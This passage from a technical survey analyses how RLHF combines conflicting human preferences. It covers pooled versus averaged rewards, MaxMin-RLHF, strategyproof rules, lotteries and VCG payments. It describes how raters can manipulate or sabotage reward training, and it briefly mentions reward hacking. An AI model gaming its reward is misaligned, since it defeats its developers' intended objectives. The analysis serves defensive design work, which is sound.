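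Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it does not determine the weights. Doubling one person's utility and halving their weight gives the same W, so the scale problem remains. The theorem conflicts with maximising the lowest reward. In the five-rater example, that rule prefers a mixture of A and B to either response alone, but a ranking that obeys the expected-utility axioms can never put a mixture above both of its parts. Someone who thinks it fairer to give each group a chance would reject the axiom that forbids this instead of the rule.

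### How far pooling departs from averaging

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, take the average reward across types of user as the goal and ask how far pooled training misses it. They assume that every type follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same curve, which amounts to assuming a common scale. Let D be the average reward of y minus that of z, and V the variance of this difference across users. The share of labels that favour y is then approximately

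σ(D) + ½ × σ″(D) × V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Pooled fitting treats the share as σ(D) alone. When D is positive, σ″(D) is negative, so disagreement makes the better response look less preferred than it is.

In one of their examples, three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
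| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, winning 50.3% of their comparisons while each of the others wins 49.8%. With equal starting probabilities and an optimisation strength of 10, training on the average rewards would produce medium summaries about 2% of the time. Training on the pooled reward would produce them about 36% of the time and each of the others 32%, so the pooled model would have learned almost nothing from strong but opposed preferences.

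Shirali and colleagues looked for similar cases in Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answers to each question as the responses and political groups as the types. On a question about how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle, the third of four answers came first in the Borda order, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda order in 306 cases and the top answer in 136. The average reward doesn't depend on those frequencies. But the researchers estimated each group's rewards from how often its members chose each answer, so a large reward could reflect agreement within the group rather than strong feeling.

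Even an unlimited number of anonymous labels isn't enough to work out the average reward, but it helps to know which pairs of judgements came from the same person. A model can then learn how often one person would choose y twice. This figure is 50% if half the raters always choose y and half never do, but 25% if every rater is undecided. Shirali and colleagues use it to estimate V and correct the DPO loss.

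If every type labels every pair, a modified DPO loss can exactly recover the best policy for the average reward by using only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one type chooses X over Y with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.4. Both choose X with probability 0.396 and both choose Y with probability 0.006. The logarithm of their ratio, 66, is 4.19, which is the sum of the two types' reward gaps, 4.60 and −0.41. In this example, the method discards about 60% of the labelled pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

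Averaging separate reward models avoids that waste, but the developer has to train and store the extra models. The developer fits one model per type of rater, relabels the data with the average reward, and then trains the policy as usual.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the true average about 89.6% of the time, and a model trained on unanimous labels agreed 93.9%. For policies trained with DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The gain was modest, and the researchers got the unanimous labels by repeatedly drawing simulated judgements until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people. According to the earlier finding of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, pooling may also lose little average utility if the comparisons come from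 the model being trained.

### Exaggerated scores

Scores make it easy for raters to exaggerate, though they seem to solve the scale problem because everyone uses the same numbers. Suppose three raters score responses X and Y from 0 to 10, and the response with the higher mean wins.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, honest | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Y, honest | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.67 |
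| X, rater 1 exaggerates | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Y, rater 1 exaggerates | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Rater 1 slightly prefers X and gets it by claiming to prefer it enormously. If rater 3 responds with 0 for X and 10 for Y, X still wins by 16 points to 15. If rater 2 exaggerates as well, the total is 20 to 10, which is just the majority's 2–1 preference for X. (The median scores favour X in every case, by 6 to 5 until rater 2 exaggerates and by 10 to 0 afterwards.)

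When there are more responses and the policy is trained on the mean score, exaggeration turns scores into approval votes. As in approval voting, a rater gains by favouring every response they value above the policy's average output, and the gain grows until each score reaches 0 or 10. Honest raters who use the middle of the scale then have less influence than strategic ones.

Raters who only compare responses can also exaggerate, by choosing more consistently than their real preferences justify. In the example with twelve raters, X wins the average with a total of 4.60 to Y's 4.46. If one of the eleven raters who lean towards Y starts choosing it 99% of the time, Y's total rises to 8.65 and Y wins.

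Normalising rewards stops raters from stretching the whole scale, but they can still move responses within it. In the earlier example where the three A-raters value B at 0.9, B wins the average by 0.94 to 0.60. If two A-raters report B as worth 0, its average falls to 0.58 and A wins. Burying B under Borda count also takes two dishonest raters, but it raises C's score, which this does not. If each model supplies only a vote on each pair, as in one of the rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, raters gain nothing by exaggerating the size of a gap.

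### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to maximise the lowest average reward of any group of raters, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It finds the groups by starting with several reward models, assigning each rater to the model that best fits their labels, refitting each model to its own raters, and repeating. At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour. The developer has to know which labels came from the same rater and choose the number of groups.

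Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu2. The table shows how well the pooled reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Reward | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
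|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | n/a | n/a | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even at a 2:1 ratio of majority to minority, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin did much better for the minority, with no visible loss for the majority. However, its reward models were trained on groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. The win rates also come from only 50 prompts.

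Real minorities supply fewer labels, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share of the data shrinks, because the method protects a group only as well as that group's reward model captures its preferences. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share a representation of what their preferences have in common. *APPA* (2026) compares three ways of combining group rewards, using survey questions that people in eight countries answered differently. In one of its tests, maximising the minimum group reward left the model less well aligned with the worst-served group than an adaptive combination did.

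A deeper difficulty is that Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 1.76 to every reward of the two raters who like B best would leave all their predicted choices unchanged. But those raters would now seem better off, and the policy that maximises the lowest reward would give A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Averaging avoids this problem because the constant raises every response's average equally. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule for combining rewards has to rank the responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant, which excludes taking the minimum.

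The size of the worst-off group doesn't affect the objective. If only one rater in a thousand liked B best and A least, the policy would still give B two-thirds of the time. A group can also gain protection by reporting that it dislikes everything, if the method uses reported levels without adjusting them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a compromise that maximises average welfare without letting anyone fall below a chosen floor. They define zero welfare as what a person would get from a random choice between the two responses. With the floor at zero, multiplying a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change whether they are above it, though it still changes their weight in the average. On chatbot preferences from 2,387 people, both pooled training and maximising the average left some people worse off than random choice would have. Raising the floor removed that harm but lowered average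 welfare, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

If a user's group is known, the system doesn't have to use the same policy for everyone. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half the users value only one response and half value only another. Any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their favourite response raises it to 1. Users can belong to several groups at once, and ten groups could produce up to 1,024 combinations, but their training method doesn't need a separate model for each. It still needs enough people from the smallest group, and it can't help when everyone has to get the same answer.

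### Voting on whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply Borda count and approval voting to AI systems that take a series of actions instead of giving one response. Each person has a separate reward function, and the candidates are all the policies the system could follow.

Policies can choose actions at random, so there are infinitely many of them, and a Borda score can't be computed by counting the policies a person ranks lower. Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. The possible lists of shares form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each person's average reward is a linear function on it. The Borda score a person gives a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume occupied by policies they like less. Under approval voting,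 a person approves of a policy if they prefer it to at least a fixed fraction α of the volume. Multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policies they prefer, so the scale of their rewards doesn't affect either rule.

With one prompt and three responses, the policies form a triangle with a response at each corner. Suppose a rater values A at 1, B at u and C at 0. The policies this rater likes less than always giving B fill a fraction u of the triangle's area, so B gets a score of u. Ranking mixtures of responses therefore shows how close B is to A, which ranking only the three responses can't. If the three raters who prefer A value B at 0.9, and the other two value B at 1, C at 0.1 and A at 0, the policy with the highest Borda score gives B 88% of the time and A 12%. If the raters who prefer A value B at 0.1 instead, it gives A 55% of the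 time and B 45%. The policy with the highest average utility would always give B in the first case and A in the second.

The method also shares Borda count's vulnerability to near-duplicates. If u is 0.5, adding a second copy of C to the pool raises an A-rater's score for B from 0.5 to 0.75, because policies that often give C now make up more of the volume.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that is better for every person than at least 1/e of the other policies, or about 37%, measured by volume in the polytope. The polytope's centre of mass is one such policy, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No larger fraction can be guaranteed in general. They also propose a max-quantile rule, which looks for the policy that maximises this fraction for the person whose fraction is lowest. That policy's Borda score is at least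 about 37% of the maximum.

Finding the approval winner is NP-hard when α is above 7/8. If people approve only of policies that are ideal for them, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a policy with more than roughly 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals among n people, unless P equals NP. The complexity of the Borda version is an open question. General-purpose optimisation software solved problems with 243 situations, six actions and ten people in under ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling random policies to estimate the volumes. A chatbot has far too many possible responses for this method to work.

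In the tests, an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index measures how unequal their normalised rewards are, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 |
| Highest lowest reward | 0.286 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 |
| Borda count | 0.023 |
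| Max-quantile | 0.019 |

The comparison puts the first two rules at a disadvantage because Alamdari and colleagues gave people's rewards random scales, combined the raw numbers under those rules, and then judged the outcomes on normalised rewards. The results show how much mismatched scales can worsen outcomes, but not whether voting on policies beats adding normalised rewards.

### Ensembles that reduce reward errors

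Developers also combine several reward models to keep training from exploiting one model's mistakes, rather than to pool raters' preferences. They train the models on the same pooled labels, with different random starting points, and use the average or the lowest of their rewards. A single model may mistakenly give a bad response a high reward, but several models are less likely to make the same mistake. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) cites a study of such ensembles, which, according to the study's title, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

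An ensemble of this kind does not represent different people. With enough labels from the five raters, and if each response's score can be fitted freely, every member would score B about 0.31 higher than A, and none would reflect the three raters who prefer A. The same code may be used to take the lowest reward across an ensemble or across groups, but the first guards against errors and the second protects whoever is worst off. More labels reduce disagreement within an ensemble but not a real conflict between groups. A developer who wants both protections can train several models on each group's labels, combine them within the group to reduce errors, and then choose a separate rule for combining the groups.

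## Can training be made resistant to strategic raters?

Developers can remove most of the incentive to misreport, but every known way of doing so has drawbacks. A rule that no rater can manipulate will sometimes produce a very bad result for the raters as a group. Methods that could produce better results rely on restrictive assumptions, payments, or facts about users that a developer may not have.

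### A model of lying raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse raters who care about the final policy and choose their labels to influence it. Each of k raters labels n pairs that the developer chose in advance. A rater's true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, and an honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with those weights. A strategic rater picks false weights and labels every pair as an honest person with those weights would. Changing a few individual labels doesn't count as strategic under this definition, which Kleine Buening and colleagues chose so that raters who correct their own random slips aren't treated as manipulators. In this model, a method is strategyproof if false weights never earn a rater more expected reward than their true ones.

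Two earlier methods fail this test even with unlimited data. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' average reward. Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). Rater 1 values only the first feature and rater 2 only the second, each with a weight of 1. If both report honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If rater 1 instead claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, their reported reward for a drops to 0 and b wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

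The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whoever has the lowest reward. Suppose rater 2 now gives both features a weight of 1/2. Response a is worth 1/2 to each rater, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2, so a has the higher minimum. If rater 1 lies, a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, so its minimum falls to 0 and b is chosen with a minimum of 3/8.

The earlier result that one rater can ruin the policy under Pessimistic Social Welfare depends on that rater lying about a feature nobody values. Suppose there are 101 raters, and 100 of them each give the first feature a weight of 0.01 and ignore everything else. Response a scores about 0.9999 on that feature, so its total reward is also about 0.9999. Response b scores 0.01 on a second feature, which only the last rater values, and about 0.99995 on a third, which nobody values. If the last rater claims to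 care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b's reported total is slightly higher than a's, and b is chosen. The raters' true total reward falls from about 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01.

This attack works because the liar can claim a weight 100 times as large as anyone else's. If the developer rescaled each rater's rewards to run from 0 to 1, option a would win by 100 to 1. But rescaling has the drawbacks described earlier.

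### The limit on strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters, even with unlimited data. With 1,000 raters, that is about 0.1%.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. Give each response a feature of its own, so that raters can rank the responses in any order. Let each rater value their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. If the method always settles on one response, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, so a strategyproof method must either obey a dictator or leave all but two responses without any chance of winning. Both can fail badly:

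- Suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The method returns a, with a total value of about 1, although b is worth almost k.
- If only two responses can ever win, the raters may all agree on a third and consider those two nearly worthless.

The paper's appendix extends the bound to policies that answer at random, but its proof has a gap. In its example, every rater has a different favourite and they all share a second choice, b. The proof assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two responses, in which case b would almost never come up. But Gibbard's 1977 theorem, as stated in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015), allows the mixture to include any strategyproof rule that depends on only one person's ranking, not just dictatorships. Drawing a rater at random and tossing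 a coin between their top two responses is strategyproof, because the rater can do no better than name their real top two. This rule would return b half the time and achieve about half the best possible welfare.

The proof works if we change the example slightly, so that each rater ranks b 50th, below 49 responses that no other rater likes, and values all 50 at almost 1. When a strategyproof lottery that treats all responses alike draws a single rater, it can't give 50th place a higher chance than any place above it, so it picks b at most 2% of the time. When it draws a pair of responses from a very large pool, the pair will rarely include b. Moving b further down brings welfare arbitrarily close to 1/k of the best. A lottery that favours certain responses in advance does no better in the worst case, because raters might dislike those responses. Randomised rules therefore face the same limit.

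If nobody values any response below zero, a developer can achieve this limit by picking one rater at random and returning their favourite response. Expected welfare is then at least 1/k of the best possible, because each rater has at least a 1/k chance of getting their favourite.

### Medians of scores

Using the median of the raters' scores for each response limits how much one rater can change the result by exaggerating. In the earlier example, three raters scored response X at 6, 6 and 2 and response Y at 5, 5 and 7, and rater 1 could make X win on the mean by claiming 10 for X and 0 for Y. The medians are 6 for X and 5 for Y whether or not rater 1 exaggerates, so X wins either way.

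With medians, however, X wins even when every rater scores honestly. Y has the higher honest total, 17 to 14, because rater 3 prefers Y by 5 points while the other two prefer X by only 1 point each. Rater 3 cannot change either median by submitting different scores.

Medians don't always prevent manipulation either. Suppose three raters give X scores of 4, 3 and 8, and give Y scores of 3, 5 and 9. Y wins with a median of 5 to X's 4. Rater 1, who slightly prefers X, can again claim 10 for X and 0 for Y. X's median rises to 8, Y's stays at 5, and X wins. A median is strategyproof when people want the final number to be close to their own, as when colleagues choose the temperature of a shared office. But these raters want one response to beat another and don't care what the winning number is.

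### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues take medians of raters' feature weights instead of their scores. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each rater's labels to estimate that rater's weights.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights behind the labels with high probability. Its radius shrinks roughly like √(d/n).
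3. Choose one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice to get a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any candidate median, and return the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee depends on a strong geometric assumption. Across all policies, the average feature values must fill a box (a hyperrectangle in d dimensions), so that training can raise or lower any feature's average without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes a feature's average if the feature's median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median weight is negative.

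Under this assumption, only the signs of the medians matter, so the algorithm is in effect a majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes a feature can only hurt their own interests by claiming to dislike it, and gains nothing by exaggerating how much they like it. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof.

Because the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, the guarantee is only approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains at most

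constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here κᵢ is larger when the rater's assigned pairs give less information about some policies. Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require good information only about the best policy, but a liar might steer training towards any policy. Raters can't change κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs, not their labels. They may still gain a little by exaggerating weights in their true direction, which makes an estimation error less likely to flip the sign. The paper proves that its bound on lost welfare still holds if they do.

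That bound on lost average welfare is

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* is the corresponding measure for the best policy alone. The factor k makes the second term very demanding, because each rater's number of comparisons has to grow faster than k² for it to shrink. With 100 raters and ten features, reducing k√(d/n) to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons per rater. The bound may be pessimistic, but no commercial rater labels anywhere near that many pairs.

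The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean. The proof relies on the median and mean converging as the number of raters grows, which is true if the raters' weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students lose 1 unit when an assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The mean weight on mentioning it is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many students take part, so the median policy would never mention the grant.

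The box assumption also fails in the simplest case, one prompt with a separate score for each response. The probabilities of the responses must add up to 1, so a policy can't make X more likely without making another response less likely. The second set of scores for X and Y is an example, and the median rule was open to manipulation there. The assumption also fails when features conflict, as brevity and thoroughness do.

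The preprint extends its results to multi-step tasks under a similar assumption. It contains no experiments, and it leaves nonlinear rewards, and therefore fully trained neural reward models, to future work.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves a weaker guarantee. It assumes that each group of raters cares only about the probability of its favourite response. Under the paper's method, a group does best by naming its true favourite. The group may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but the paper proves a limit on that gain when all groups respond to one another's strategies.

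### Choosing responses by lottery

Borda count becomes strategyproof if a developer picks the winner by lottery, with each response's chance proportional to its points, instead of choosing the response with the highest total. If three of the five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. The lottery picks A with probability 6/15, B with 7/15 and C with 2/15.

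If one A-rater buries B by reporting A, C, B, the probabilities become 6/15, 6/15 and 3/15. This moves 1/15 of the probability from B to C and leaves A's unchanged. If the rater values A at 1, B at u and C at 0, their expected value falls by u/15.

No other false ranking helps the rater either. A rater's ballot adds 2/15 to the probability of one response and 1/15 to that of another, and leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged. The rater's expected utility is therefore highest when the larger share goes to their first choice and the smaller to their second. The same argument holds for any number of responses, because the points never increase down the ballot.

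Salvador Barberà studied this rule in the 1970s. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), several later authors rediscovered it, apparently without knowing of his work. There are two ways to run the lottery:

- Draw a rater, then return their first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) calls any rule of this form a point-voting scheme.
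- Draw two responses, then draw a rater and return whichever of the two that rater prefers.

A supporting-size scheme also draws two responses, but each one's chance of winning depends on how many raters prefer it to the other. Every strategyproof lottery that treats all raters alike and all responses alike is a mixture of a point-voting scheme and a supporting-size scheme. The next table compares three such lotteries for the five raters.

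| Lottery | A | B | C | Effect if one A-rater buries B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to Borda points | 40% | 47% | 13% | B falls to 40%, C rises to 20% |
| In proportion to majority contests won | 67% | 33% | 0 | None |
| A random rater's favourite | 60% | 40% | 0 | None |

Proportional Borda returns C 13% of the time, although all five raters prefer B to C. The problem gets worse with more responses. Even if every rater puts the same response first, the chance of returning it from among m responses is only 2/m, or 22% with nine responses and 2% with 100. The lottery based on majority contests also gives a response at most a 2/m chance. A developer would have to reduce the pool to a few good responses first, and raters could then gain by influencing which ones remain.

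Returning a random rater's favourite, a rule voting theorists call random dictatorship, avoids this waste. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) describes Gibbard's result that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof lotteries that never return an option everyone ranks below the same alternative. The raters' chances of being drawn can differ, but must not depend on their ballots. The rule ignores second choices, so if every rater had a different favourite and they all ranked B a close second, B would never win. It can also miss a Condorcet winner, as it does 40% of the time here.

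Gibbard's standard requires that voting honestly give a voter at least as much expected utility as any lie, for every set of utilities that fits their true ranking. This is demanding, because a rule fails even if a lie would benefit only voters with unusual utilities.

### Pooled training as a lottery

Standard reward training already acts like a strategyproof lottery under certain conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training can have the same average effect on everyone's welfare as letting a randomly drawn rater answer each query. They assume that the model chooses between two responses in each query, receives the same mix of queries in use as in training, and picks each response with the probability that its fitted reward predicts.

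This is because the first-order condition for fitting the reward, with shared features, makes the gaps between predicted and observed choices cancel out along every feature. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, so replacing the predicted choices with the raters' observed ones leaves everyone's average welfare unchanged.

If honest raters always pick the response they prefer, pooled training is strategyproof under these conditions. A label can only make the chosen response more likely, so a rater has no reason to pick the other one. But if honest labels are noisy, raters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one of 100 equally active raters would honestly choose X over Y 60% of the time. Choosing X every time would raise the chance of X on that query from, say, 50% to 50.4%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a more extreme report always helps the rater a little more, so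 there is no best report.

If every rater exaggerates this way as much as possible, the labels become deterministic, and the model behaves as if a randomly chosen rater with no doubts had answered each query. Raters with strong preferences lose influence, because those with weak preferences now choose just as consistently.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that burying helps a rater under strong optimisation, as the five-rater example shows. Suppose the model must choose between A and B, A and C, or B and C, each a third of the time. The fitted rewards reproduce every response's average win rate, so across all queries the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15. This is the proportional Borda lottery, in which a rater who buries B helps only C.

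A chatbot chooses among all its possible responses, not between two at a time, and under strong optimisation most of the probability taken from B goes to A, as shown earlier. If the reward is the logarithm of the Borda points and all responses start with equal probability, then at an optimisation strength of 1 the optimal policy is the proportional lottery, and burying never benefits a rater. At a strength of 10, one A-rater who buries B raises A's probability from 18% to 50%, and the rater benefits unless they like B almost exactly as much as A. The protection comes from randomness in the model's answers, which developers usually remove in training.

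### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider holding a separate vote on every query. The vote can use majority rule, or any other rule that follows unanimous choices and never makes a response less likely when it gains a vote. This is strategyproof even when preferences conflict on many queries. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote has only two options and a rater's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each query.

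The developer can use a model of each rater's preferences to supply the votes while the system is running, instead of asking people, and one trained model can match the average effect of the random-rater rule, or come as close as desired. This assumes that the developer knows each rater's preferences. In practice, the developer would have to estimate them from labels, which brings back the errors that made the pessimistic median only approximately strategyproof.

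Random dictatorship performs worst when a minority cares a lot and the majority barely cares. If a random student decided whether to mention the Pell Grant, the assistant would mention it 20% of the time. Average utility would be 0.24 units higher than if it were never mentioned, compared with 0.6 for a coin toss and 1.2 for always mentioning it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rule can fall short of the best possible welfare by an unlimited factor, whatever weights it gives the raters. This result is worse than the 1/k limit because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so a person's welfare can be negative.

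They found milder losses with preferences fitted to real choices. In the next table, the loss is the share of the best possible welfare that random dictatorship fails to achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each of the two options, so it would be 1 if everyone agreed.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
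| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. Random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than pooled training or maximising the average when choices were close to deterministic, although it still left some people in the chatbot data worse off than a coin toss would have. The food-donation data came from only 19 people. The figures also have the scale problem described earlier, because they add up utilities fitted to each person's choices. Nobody in these datasets could vote strategically, so the figures measure how much welfare the rule loses, not how well it prevents lying.

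### Charging for influence

Payments can protect a rule that accounts for strength of preference. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

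Without payments, a group that sees some value in every response, but prefers some to others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the other groups report, provided that the trained model gives every response some probability. They also show that a group that already values its least favourite response at zero can usually gain by lying.

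Their remedy adapts a standard payment rule from auction theory, known as VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each group pays for the harm its participation does to the others:

payment = others' welfare if the group stays out − others' welfare if it takes part.

Both terms include the training penalty. The scores used for the medians show how the payments work if each point is worth a dollar and there is no penalty. Y wins by 17 to 14. Without rater 3, X would have won by 12 to 10, so rater 3 pays $2 but still gains, since Y is worth $5 more to them than X. Raters 1 and 2 pay nothing because Y would have won even if either had been absent. If rater 1 claims 10 for X and 0 for Y, X wins by 18 to 12. The other two raters then get $8 of value instead of $12, so rater 1 pays $4 for an improvement worth $1. Rater 1 no longer benefits from exaggerating, and rater 3's stronger preference still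 counts.

Sun and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then every group's best strategy, whatever the others report. If the company's copy of each reward model is off by at most ε for any response, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying. If the training objective changes smoothly with the reports, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

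The researchers tested the scheme with models based on Llama-2-7B. One test set harmlessness against humour, and another set the quality of summaries against their faithfulness. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate its differences from the other group, and both lies raised its reward when there were no payments. With payments, a group got the highest reward, net of its payment, by reporting honestly. The researchers scripted the lies and chose each outcome from a fixed set of models, which they made by averaging the weights of models trained on single rewards. The tests confirm that the arithmetic works on real models, but they don't show whether people would respond to the payments.

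The payments require an extra training run without each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The company can look for the best alternative among models saved during the main run. This costs no extra training, but honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.
- It can stop the extra runs early. Honesty remains optimal, but the company may end up paying some groups.

The scheme is better suited to organisations that buy a shared model than to hired raters, who expect to be paid for labelling. Participants must state their preferences in money, so wealthy groups can afford more influence. The scheme also depends on adding up rewards, so it doesn't work with objectives such as MaxMin-RLHF's. Like other VCG schemes, it is vulnerable to collusion. If raters 1 and 2 both claim 10 for X and 0 for Y, X wins by 22 to 7. X would still have won if either one alone had been absent, so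 neither pays anything. A single person with two accounts could do the same.

Auction designers sometimes train a rule with a penalty on regret, the most any participant could gain by lying. Reward training could in principle use the same method, and developers could run its search for profitable lies as an audit. But An and Du report that the search can miss the most profitable lies, so a rule may look safe in training and fail against a more determined manipulator.

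### Giving accurate raters more weight

Developers can also use influence itself as the reward for honesty. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study training in rounds, for example one a week. In each round, raters report the probability that one response is better than another, and the system trains on a weighted average of their reports. It then releases the model, observes which responses customers actually prefer, and updates each rater's weight:

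new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the difference between the rater's report and the customers' choice, recorded as 1 or 0, and α controls how quickly weights change. If a rater believes that the probability is q and reports r, their expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when r = q. A rater who believes 70% and says so has an expected error of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 100% has an expected error of 0.30 and loses more weight. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for someone who wants as much total weight as possible.

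With a suitable α, the system's total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the best single rater by an amount that grows only like √T, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. With a plain average or a median, the gap need not shrink. Hao and Duan find that even a median gives raters a reason to misreport in their setting, because raters who want the system to adopt their number will try to guess where the median will fall. Their simulations on summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the theory, but they generated both the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random.

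The guarantee depends on raters wanting weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real manipulators care about the final policy. Such a rater could answer honestly for months to build up weight, then use it to lie about the few prompts they care about. The threat of losing weight can't deter lying in the last round, because no rounds follow.

The method also needs a correct answer to check reports against. On a contested question, customers' choices show only what most of them prefer. Suppose 60% of customers choose A over B, and one rater reports a firm preference for B while another reports 60% for A. Their expected squared errors are 0.60 and 0.24. With α at 0.2, close to the recommended value for 100 raters and 100 rounds, the first rater ends up with less than a thousandth of the second rater's weight. To keep their influence, raters in the minority would have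 to predict what other people want instead of reporting their own preferences.

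## Do real raters behave strategically?

People adjust their feedback when they know how an algorithm will use it, but there is little direct evidence that raters misreport to influence a shared reward model. The closest experiment used a music player. Studies of AI raters mostly measure inconsistency, which is a poor indicator of strategic behavior. Studies of leaderboard rigging show what attackers could do but don't measure how often anyone does it.

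### Four explanations for one result

Suppose only 60% of raters prefer response B to response C, although B looks clearly better. Four kinds of behaviour could produce that figure:

- **Honest disagreement:** 40% of the raters really do prefer C.
- **Carelessness:** 80% of the raters click at random, and the rest choose B.
- **Strategic misreporting:** 40% prefer B to C but choose C, because a loss for B helps their favourite, A.
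- **Sabotage:** 40% choose the worse response to damage the model, or for an outside reason such as winning a bet.

A strategyproof rule removes the reason to misreport strategically, but it doesn't remove the reason for sabotage, because a rater who wants the model to give the worst response can still vote for it.

| Behaviour | Same pair shown again | Pairs with an obvious answer | A different rule announced |
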